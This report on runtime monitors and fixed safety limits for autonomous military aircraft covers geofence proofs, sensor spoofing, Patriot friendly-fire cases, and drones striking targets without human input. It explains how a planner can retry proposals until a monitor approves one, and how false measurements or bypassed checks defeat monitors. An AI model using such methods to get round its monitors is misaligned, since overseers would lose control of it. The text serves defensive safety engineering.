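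Extra distance can also cover short sensor faults. In the paper's driving example, a car in the lowest-risk state can misjudge its risk for two cycles before it breaks its safe-distance rule. In the next state it can misjudge for one cycle, and in the riskiest state it has to judge its risk correctly every cycle.

Engineers can account for the first two rows of the table by measuring the drone's performance and designing for the worst results. A monitor designed for braking of 3 m/s² and a one-second delay would intervene 87 m from the fence. This widens the strip along the fence where the drone can't fly at full speed.

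Engineers can also monitor whether a proof's assumptions hold while the system runs. *Confidence Composition* (2021) combines the outputs of several monitors, each watching one assumption, into an estimate of the chance that the verified guarantee applies at that moment. A drone with such monitors could detect that it was braking poorly and slow down for the rest of the patrol. However, the estimate is only as good as the monitors, and it gives a probability rather than a yes-or-no guarantee.

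The proof also requires that the planner's commands reach the motors only through the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the no-bypass assumption. It fails if the planner can write to the geofence file, or if a shortcut skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence, since a faulty planner can report high confidence every time.

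Monitoring cannot solve the problem in the last row. The proof shows that the drone will not cross the line stored in its memory. To validate that the line is where the commander wanted it, somebody has to compare it with a map.

### False measurements

The assumption that satellite-navigation signals are accurate is the easiest of these for an enemy to attack. If false signals make the fence look 80 m farther away than it is, the switching monitor doesn't intervene until the apparent distance is 60 m, when the drone is already 20 m past the fence. The drone then travels 10 m during the delay and 50 m while braking, so it stops 80 m past the fence. The barrier filter also lets the drone go 80 m too far, because it brings it to rest at the false line. Both controls behave exactly as proved, and the drone's log shows a normal flight inside the fence.

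More sensors can help a monitor withstand false measurements. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when a monitor can still make the right decision while an attacker controls some of its measurements. The paper is about mobile-phone networks, where phones can send false reports to a learned controller, but the mathematics applies to any system with a suitable linear model. With no measurement noise, a monitor can withstand q false channels without interrupting a system that is well inside its limits only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the system's state.

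If up to q channels may be false, the remaining channels must still be sufficient after any 2q are removed, because the monitor can't identify which ones are false. If a drone has two position sensors and they disagree, either could be false. With three, two correct sensors outvote one false one, and removing any two still leaves one that gives the position. The monitor needs only the quantities that its rule uses. A geofence monitor uses the distance to the fence and the speed toward it, so false altitude readings don't affect it.

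Adding a channel that an attacker can't influence helps a monitor much more than adding an ordinary one. In Al-Eryani's model of a six-cell network, a monitor with two trusted counters could tolerate one false channel. With three, it could tolerate all six channels fed by phones being false at once, because the trusted counters alone determined the state.

The drone's best candidate for a trusted channel is an inertial unit, which estimates position by adding up accelerations and uses no radio. But its errors grow with time, and even a good aircraft unit can drift by about 1.8 km in an hour. No point in a strip five kilometres wide is more than 2.5 km from an edge, so after about 80 minutes on inertial data alone, the monitor could not confirm that the drone was inside the strip.

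When too few measurements are uncorrupted, the monitor has to give up either safety or some of the drone's usefulness. Al-Eryani simulated this with a system that was safe as long as its state stayed below 1. One monitor accepted whichever explanation of the measurements the attacker preferred. It never raised an alarm, and the state reached 52.9. Another monitor switched to the fallback controller as soon as any explanation consistent with the measurements implied a dangerous state, and it kept the state below 0.6.

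The cautious monitor can't miss a danger as long as the true state is among the explanations it considers. But an attacker who can push the system toward its limit can make the monitor call the fallback controller whenever he likes. An enemy who couldn't lure the patrol drone over the fence could still make it stop and hover. Hovering is better than crossing the fence, but it may be all the enemy needs if he only wants the drone out of the way for ten minutes.

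### Monitors with known error rates

Monitors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Al-Eryani describes work by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as a sensor with measured rates of missed and false alarms and a measured spread of delays. Kaczmarek uses these measurements to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Like any fault rate, this limit is of little use against a deliberate attack.

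A measured error rate can mislead even without an attacker. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe commands, and a planner that makes a new proposal after each refusal. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of k unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. This can happen in normal operation, because generating proposals until one passes is an ordinary way to run a modern planner.

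Their remedy is for the monitor to calculate the whole set of acceptable commands from the sensor data, independently of what the planner proposes. Retrying then gains the planner nothing, since an unsafe command can get through only if the set itself is wrong. Over a whole mission, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the drone's true state is ever outside the region where the monitor estimates it to be. Each ε is the chance of an error in calculating the set at one step, and Σ adds these up over the mission. The last term, η, is the chance that the design fails in some other way, for example because the fallback controller doesn't work as verified.

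If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. Suppose Γ is 1 in 1,000 and η is 1 in 10,000 (both figures are invented). The risk is then at most 1.1 in 1,000, whichever planner is flying the drone. The most precise argument for deterministic controls may be that they add no statistical risk of their own, so engineers can concentrate on the sensors and the design.

For complicated machines, it may be impossible to write h as a formula, so some researchers train a neural network to supply it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain that such a network serves as a proof of safety once verified, but that verifying it for every possible state takes too much computation as systems grow. They instead check its conditions while the machine is running.

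*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for machines subject to random disturbances. Unlike h, its function B is high when the machine is in danger. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and it must not rise on average. If that condition holds everywhere, a machine that starts at B = 0.02 has at least a 98 per cent chance of staying safe.

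The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, because if the certificate is valid, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever getting that high. An alarm is therefore evidence that the certificate no longer fits the machine, but it doesn't mean that the machine is about to do something dangerous.

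*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees a limit on false alarms but tests accuracy only by experiment. A limit on false alarms does not limit missed alarms, which matter more for a weapon. Even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Even the caps can fail in use. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose movements come from a model that takes in images and instructions. One monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, had a rate of 26.5 per cent. In more than half of the episodes where the timing could be compared, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last point at which intervention could have helped. Some late alarms were hard to avoid, because that point often came early. All the failures were tasks that the robot didn't finish in time, so the results may not apply to collisions. The geofence monitor's task is easier,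 because a formula gives the last useful point in metres.

### Letting the monitor use AI outputs

Safety standards generally forbid monitors from relying on AI outputs, for much the same reason that an interlock that reads the detector's label doesn't count as independent under MIL-STD-882. The ban makes monitors overcautious, because a simple monitor has little information about its surroundings.

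*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a safe exception, using a simulated car. The car's monitor applies a geometric method to laser-scanner data and is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. Because the monitor can't see lane markings, it also brakes for obstacles in the next lane. The researchers therefore let it use the lane lines that the car's AI component finds.

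They allow this because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. They prohibit the monitor from using anything that feeds into the AI's obstacle detection, such as a preprocessed image, because a single fault there could cause both the AI and the monitor to miss an obstacle.

In the test runs, the AI component missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the AI alone, while the older and newer monitors both stopped it every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs with the older monitor and in seven of ten with the newer one.

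The guarantee applies only if obstacles stand still and the sensors work, and the tests assume correct lane lines. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway, so the exception creates no new kind of failure. But by their own formulas, when lane and obstacle detection fail together, failure is more likely with the newer monitor than with the older one. If each fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to the next component, the chance of failure is 50 per cent with the older monitor, 62.5 per cent with the newer one and 75 per cent with no monitor. Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and laser data, so fog or an attack could plausibly make them fail together.

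By the same rule, the patrol drone's monitor could check the satellite position using a neural network that compares the camera's view to a stored map. The planner could not then use that network's output.

Another approach is to bound the AI component's error. In Rober, Rose and How's *GUARDIAN* (2026), a neural network estimates the machine's state, and verification tools calculate during operation how far changes to the observation could shift that estimate. The filter then keeps the machine safe for every state within those bounds. In simulations, it stopped attacks that would otherwise have broken the safety limits. It protects only against changes the designers allowed for, and if they allow for very large ones, the bounds may become too wide to leave the machine any useful command.

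### Why "hostile vehicle" has no such function

The geofence proof used quantities that sensors can measure, a number h that a computer can calculate from them, and an equation for how the drone's commands change h. A rule against attacking anything except a hostile vehicle has none of these.

Whether a truck is hostile depends on who is in it and what they intend to do. The drone's cameras measure shape, colour, heat and movement. Suppose two identical pickups with identical machine guns drive along the same road, one carrying enemy fighters and the other a militia allied with the base. Any function of these measurements gives the same result for both trucks, so it must misclassify one of them.

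Wan and colleagues prove a general limit that applies here, although they had control commands in mind. Take two situations that call for different decisions. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows an action in the situation where it is wrong, and β the chance that it refuses the action where it is right. Let δ measure how well the available data separates the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

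α + β + δ ≥ 1

For the two pickups, δ is 0. An interlock that allowed an attack on the militia at most 1 per cent of the time would have to refuse at least 99 per cent of attacks on the enemy. No algorithm can do better unless further observation shows the trucks behaving differently, for instance because one of them opens fire on the base.

Under the theorem, a system can still operate safely without telling the situations apart. Designers can prevent the ambiguous situation, perhaps by keeping allied vehicles out of the strip. The monitor can allow only actions that are acceptable in both cases, such as following the truck without firing. Or it can hand over control to the fallback, which for a weapon means holding fire until a person decides.

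The word "vehicle" alone is difficult, because the detector has no complete specification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that in open environments the link between sensor data and a concept like "vehicle" is often incomplete, and that better perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty. The paper recommends that a perception component report "unknown" when it can't support a label.

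Even a perfect label for the truck would not give the drone a barrier function, because no steering command makes a truck more or less hostile. Near the fence, by contrast, the drone can always brake to keep h from becoming negative. Runtime assurance also relies on recovery, and no fallback controller can reverse the deaths of the people in the truck once the missile has hit it.

Engineers can write a fixed rule based on a measurable but imperfect sign of hostility. For example, the release interlock could stay locked unless radar shows a vehicle within 200 m of the gate and approaching at more than 60 km/h. Engineers could then prove that, as long as the radar readings are correct, the interlock never opens in any other case. The proof would not show that the vehicle is hostile, because an ambulance rushing a casualty to the base would meet the same condition.

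### What statistical guarantees offer

Where proof is impossible, engineers can sometimes guarantee how often a system will be wrong. Zheng and colleagues point to conformal methods, which turn an AI component's scores into statements with a known error rate. For the detector, engineers would take perhaps 1,000 labelled pictures not used in its training, record the score it gave the correct label in each, and find the cutoff that 95 per cent of those scores exceed. For each new picture, the computer would list every label that scores above the cutoff, and the list would include the correct one about 95 per cent of the time. The interlock could stay closed unless the list contained only "armed truck".

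This guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands how the detector works, but the 95 per cent is an average over all vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is a minibus, the lists could include the correct label for 99 per cent of the other vehicles but only 59 per cent of the minibuses, and the average would still be 95 per cent.

Other monitors estimate the probability that something is about to go wrong. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft that has to decide whether to land while vehicles move near the runway. The paper points out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it relies on camera reports of where the vehicles are. The paper's own monitor is meant never to estimate a lower risk than the ideal one would, which makes it cautious, but it can still be wrong whenever the ideal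 monitor is.

All these error rates assume that conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a term for changed conditions in its formula. The chance that its monitor misses a fault is at most the designer's target, plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, plus a term from 0 to 1 that measures how far conditions have changed. With a target of 5 per cent, 99 examples and no change in conditions, the limit is 6 per cent. An enemy who repaints his trucks or waits for fog can push the last term toward 1, and the limit then no longer rules out the monitor missing every fault.

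## Flight and range tests of fixed limits on autonomous aircraft

The geofence proof assumes the drone moves as its equations predict, and only flight tests can show whether a real aircraft does. One of the closest tests of such a proof took place over the California desert in September 2024, on a fighter jet flown by a human pilot.

### Guardrails on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues built their safety filter, Guardrails, into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software. Their paper of March 2026 reports 14 test points over five flights. (Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety software of this kind.)

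The fallback manoeuvre was a level U-turn, which the filter blended into the pilot's commands as the aircraft neared a limit. The fallback's share could rise from 0 to 1. Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down near the minimum altitude by asking for 0.4 g, while the fallback asks for 1.2 g. If the fallback's share is one half, the aircraft gets 0.8 g. (One g is the load in steady level flight. At 4 g, pilots feel four times their normal weight.)

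The g-load limit was cruder. The software cut any command above 4 g to 4 g and raised any command below 0.2 g to 0.2 g. In the tests, the pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed at the limit, but the measured load briefly went over it |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them |
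| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward it | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed inside |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked away and pulled up, and the pilot later took over |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | Fence and floor held, with small overshoots in load |

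The aircraft never crossed the fence or left its altitude band. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the researchers had modelled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response is more complicated. Capping the command slightly below 4 g would probably solve this, but it would also reduce manoeuvrability somewhat.

The pilot kept some control throughout the altitude test because the fallback's share of control never reached 1. At the fence, that share was close to 1, so rolling toward the boundary had almost no effect. The pilot regained control when turning away. A drawback of sharing control was that the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor, as the fallback's share rose and fell. The filter also started to act fairly far above the floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

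The filter's model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees takes about 18 seconds to turn 90 degrees, during which a 20 m/s wind toward the fence carries it roughly 370 m. The filter would detect the drift because it keeps reading the aircraft's position, but it would still underestimate how far the aircraft will travel toward the fence during the turn. Engineers would have to add the drift to the margin, as they would a longer braking distance on the patrol drone.

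A pilot trying to break the limits is a fair substitute for a badly trained AI component, but no AI component flew in these tests. An AI component can change its commands much faster than a pilot can, which might make the bobbing near the floor worse. The proof also assumes that the incoming commands don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A controller that picks from a fixed list of manoeuvres can violate that assumption.

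The human pilot may also have supplied limits that the filter lacked. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails did not control airspeed. A trained pilot knows the danger of flying too slowly, but an AI component might keep pulling up until the wings stopped producing enough lift. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the airflow. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related filter to constrain a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

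### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has far more experience with the older fixed rule in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16s have carried since late 2014. The system takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out, become disoriented or been distracted. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

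The Auto GCAS computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored profile of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, it acts when the two touch. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and a constant 250 m/s needs about 450 m of height to level out at 5 g, and if the roll takes a second, it loses another 180 m first. Without a safety margin, the system would not act until the aircraft was about 630 m above the ground, three and a half seconds before impact.

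The system acts this late because pilots dive toward the ground on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, requires it to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. A pilot who gets an unwanted 5 g pull during an attack may lose the target and will probably trust the system less.

In the latest count, which dates from late 2024 or earlier, Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the 13 was a student who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The system started the recovery, and he came round in time to help pull up. His case is strong evidence that a fixed rule can be worth trusting over a human pilot, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died without it.

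There is much less evidence on needless activations. The Air Force does not appear to have published a count of them from normal service, and engineers are still working on the problem. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), for example, proposes a design based on a type of control barrier function.

There is no complete public list of crashes that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the share of crashes it can prevent at 98 per cent, but this is a claim about capability, not a result from service. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes in the last two months of 2014, just after the Air Force had begun fitting the system. One crashed into the Gulf of Mexico after becoming disoriented, and the other hit the ground on a landing approach in the Middle East.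 Air & Space Forces Magazine describes both crashes but does not specify whether either aircraft had the system yet.

Some of Auto GCAS's limits follow from its design. It needs satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. If the position is wrong, the computer checks the aircraft's path against the wrong terrain. The system must also let pilots land, so it has to tolerate some flight toward the ground.

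Pilots can override Auto GCAS, so they can tolerate an occasional needless activation. An AI pilot should not have that override, because a faulty AI could cancel a maneuver needed to avoid a crash. Without an override, the aircraft would complete every needless maneuver, so a version for uncrewed aircraft would need a lower false alarm rate than pilots now accept.

### AI dogfights in the X-62A

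The X-62A had flown under AI control well before Guardrails, within an older set of limits. In late 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying AI agents on it in a programme called Air Combat Evolution. DARPA's *ACE* describes flights in 2023 as the first in which AI fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range.

The agents had learned by playing out billions of simulated manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they regularly beat human pilots in the simulator, but that those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such a rule before the live flights. The agents then flew 21 missions without an opponent. In the dogfights that followed, they flew defensively at first and attacked only later, often coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. The Air Force has classified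 the results.

The main fixed control was a late-1990s system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip is "disconcerting" because things "still look like they're going bad initially". He also said that none of these AI flights carried more risk than normal F-16 flying, because of the trips.

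The trips let engineers change the AI quickly. Air Force Research Laboratory staff reported that they could fly an agent, update it with the new data and fly it again within hours.

Safety pilots could also switch off the AI themselves, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the AI could still have set off an automatic trip every few minutes without a pilot using the switch. The number of trips per flight would better measure how much the AI depended on its limits, but the Air Force has not released it.

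The X-62A has since taken on harder tasks. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) covers flights in which an agent practised evading a missile. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet in eight flights, using data from an onboard infrared sensor. Real sensor data makes the test more demanding because a sensor can lose its target or follow the wrong one. The Air Force is also preparing ordinary F-16s for AI agents, and Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026) reports that flights with pilots aboard have begun.

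### Uncrewed fighters

A safety trip hands control to a person in the cockpit, so an uncrewed aircraft can't simply copy it. The US Air Force now has two uncrewed fighters in production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In the October test the article describes, the F-22's pilot sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software determined how to carry them out.

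On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. No one was hurt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, this autopilot is separate from the mission software, the "AI pilot". The failure was therefore in the flight software, where designers also put the limits meant to contain the AI.

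The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvres and had made only about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot has made nearly 700,000. Trimble reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the new autopilot also has to scale its command limits with the aircraft's speed, which Alexander called really complicated. A proof about those limits would have assumed the correct weight, much as the patrol drone's braking distance assumes the correct load.

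Both types have since fired missiles. In July, a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a virtual target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November, a YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), an Air Force release, states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general who says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator gives the order and the aircraft does the rest. The test showed that the aircraft fires a missile when ordered to, but not that a release interlock would stop it from firing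 without an order. To check the interlock, testers would have to send the aircraft false, incomplete and out-of-order messages and confirm that it does not release a weapon.

### The Swedish strike test

In January 2026, a drone in Sweden chose a target and attacked it without further human input. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the low-cost munition, and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, supplied the AI. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which credits Ars Technica with the story. The drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

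People had set some limits beforehand, including the type of target, an armoured engineering vehicle. They started the mission with a button, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The map would be a geofence only if it confined the drone to an area rather than just helping it navigate.

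The limit on target type is weak because it depends on the detector's label. The standby pilot was a better safeguard against a wrong label, but could not step in if an enemy jammed communications. Scaleout advertises the drone's ability to work under jamming, so the test had a protection that the drone would lack in its intended use.

Scaleout has described another flight, in snow at −18 °C, on which the drone ran a small detector on a cheap commercial computer. The drone can estimate an object's distance without a range sensor by comparing the object's known size with its apparent size in the image. But the known size comes from the detector's label, so if the detector mistakes a car 4.5 m long for an engineering vehicle 7 m long, the computer will place the car more than 50% farther away than it is. The drone would then apply a rule against striking anything outside a boundary to the wrong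 position, even with perfect satellite navigation.

Most of the published detail comes from Scaleout itself, which released a video of the demonstration. The accounts include timings but no log of the labels and scores that the detector gave each object. An investigator would need that log to see how close the detector came to choosing something else. Tom's Hardware describes logging in a separate demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, where a computer in Uppsala lost its connection, stored its detections and sent them when it reconnected. A strike drone that explodes or crashes can't send its log afterwards, so it would have to transmit the log before the attack or carry a recorder that survives.

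### How many clean trials are enough

If a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 trials.

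| Record | Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails test points, as its designers scored them | 14 | About 1 in 5 |
| AI flights on the X-62A before the dogfights, with no takeover by a safety pilot | 21 | About 1 in 7 |
| Automatic pull-ups in Auto GCAS testing by 2010, reported by Air Combat Command | 1,670 | About 1 in 557 |
| The Swedish strike | 1 | 95 in 100 |

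The rule of three is only approximate for small numbers, so the last row uses the exact formula. The first row also depends on what counts as a failure. If briefly going over 4 g counts, Guardrails had at least one failure and the rule of three does not apply. Testers should settle such definitions before the flights, when nobody knows which definition will make the results look better.

Forty-three flights were too few to give much confidence in the new YFQ-42A autopilot. Even if all of them had gone well, the failure rate could have been as high as 7 per cent. With one crash, the upper limit is just under 11 per cent. The nearly 700,000 flights of the standard autopilot don't lower that limit, because they tested different software on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard.

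Showing that a system is highly reliable takes an enormous number of trials. Regulators usually want a catastrophic failure of an airliner system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take all 1,000 of the planned uncrewed fighters more than 340 years of flying day and night.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that nobody changes the system. The Guardrails flights all took place within two weeks at one base, and engineers chose the test points. An enemy will look for conditions that the tests left out. After an update, earlier flights no longer count in full as evidence, which is a serious problem for an AI component that engineers retrain every few weeks.

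Test evidence about fixed limits can stay relevant for longer than evidence about the agents they constrain. Engineers replaced the X-62A's agents within hours but kept the core of its safety trips the same, so each flight added to the evidence about the trips even when it added little about the next agent.

If engineers also have a proof, the flights only need to check its assumptions, such as the patrol drone's braking and delay with the heaviest load, a nearly empty battery and a strong wind toward the fence. A few dozen flights might be enough. Engineers can't shorten the detector's tests this way, because no equation connects its performance on trucks it has seen with its performance on a repainted truck.

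## What failures in combat and operations show

Flight tests cover only the conditions that engineers choose, so they can miss problems that arise in war, such as equipment arriving late or buildings changing use after they are put on a target list. Armed forces rarely publish details of failures in combat, but two official bodies released findings on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The shootdowns weaken the case for trusting fixed rules, because the rules worked as written and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

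### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system in which a radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them and a crew can fire missiles at them. Late on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the jet descended toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters like Patriot's. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

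The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot computer identified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Engineers could have verified that the software matched its specification and still missed this mistake, because the specification itself was too broad for that threat.

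The computer also used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado didn't answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit might not have displayed. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any signal during the mission. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, but nobody had loaded the codes. A power failure might have disabled that mode too, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

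The patrol drone is safe when it receives no messages from its operator, because the release interlock keeps the firing circuit open until they arrive. The Patriot's rules, however, counted a failure to reply toward labeling a target hostile. This made sense because a real missile never replies, but it meant that a broken part in an allied aircraft made the battery more likely to fire at that aircraft.

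The battery kills allies if its criteria for a hostile missile are too broad, because those criteria permit force. Geofences and interlocks block force, so when somebody draws a geofence too small, the patrol drone misses some targets. The Tornado case is therefore strong evidence against letting a fixed rule identify targets, but much weaker evidence against geofences and interlocks.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed this incident and two others. In April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News reported that in the third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

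Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very accurate rule for identifying missiles can be dangerous. A rule that recognised every real missile and mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000 would label nine missiles correctly and about four aircraft wrongly, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, the same rule would probably produce no false labels. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

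Different fixed rules might have saved the Tornado, such as narrower criteria written for Iraq's own missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A Patriot's software could block firing into such a corridor, but an enemy who learned its location could send a missile along it. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. The Tornado's crew would probably have learned from such a check that their IFF was broken.

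### Automation bias

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could have held off. The RAF board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. The Cove puts the time from the classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. An operator may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, or may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Army's training for Patriot crews encouraged the first kind of mistake. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats more than on recognising false alarms.

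However, automation bias may not fully explain the shootdown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider airspace. Their display showed a missile symbol coming straight at them, and their IFF signal went unanswered. Even an unbiased crew might have fired on that evidence. The board thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. People can correct a classification rule only if they have information that the rule didn't use, or time to gather some.

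Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that the operator's role in air defence has changed from active controller to passive supervisor. Some operators appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the system made its targeting decisions. The Defense Science Board wanted to reverse this change in role by giving Patriot operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

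Adding controls helps little unless operators also have more time. A fixed rule could make the crew wait 20 seconds before firing, but a missile flying at 700 m/s covers 14 km in that time, and if the missile is real, the battery may not survive the delay. People preparing a target list usually have much longer, but they may still hurry. War on the Rocks (2026) cites reports from Gaza in which officers described spending only 20 seconds on a target that an algorithm had identified. Israel denies the wider allegation that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, partly through an AI targeting system.

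### Drones that attacked without a link

In June 2026 a report claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones to identify and attack targets with no human in the loop. The Homeland Security Newswire commentary *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the details to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. By his account, the drones no longer had a communications link, relied on their onboard AI, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. A drone developer has an interest in making such weapons sound effective, and the commentary cites no flight log or official confirmation.

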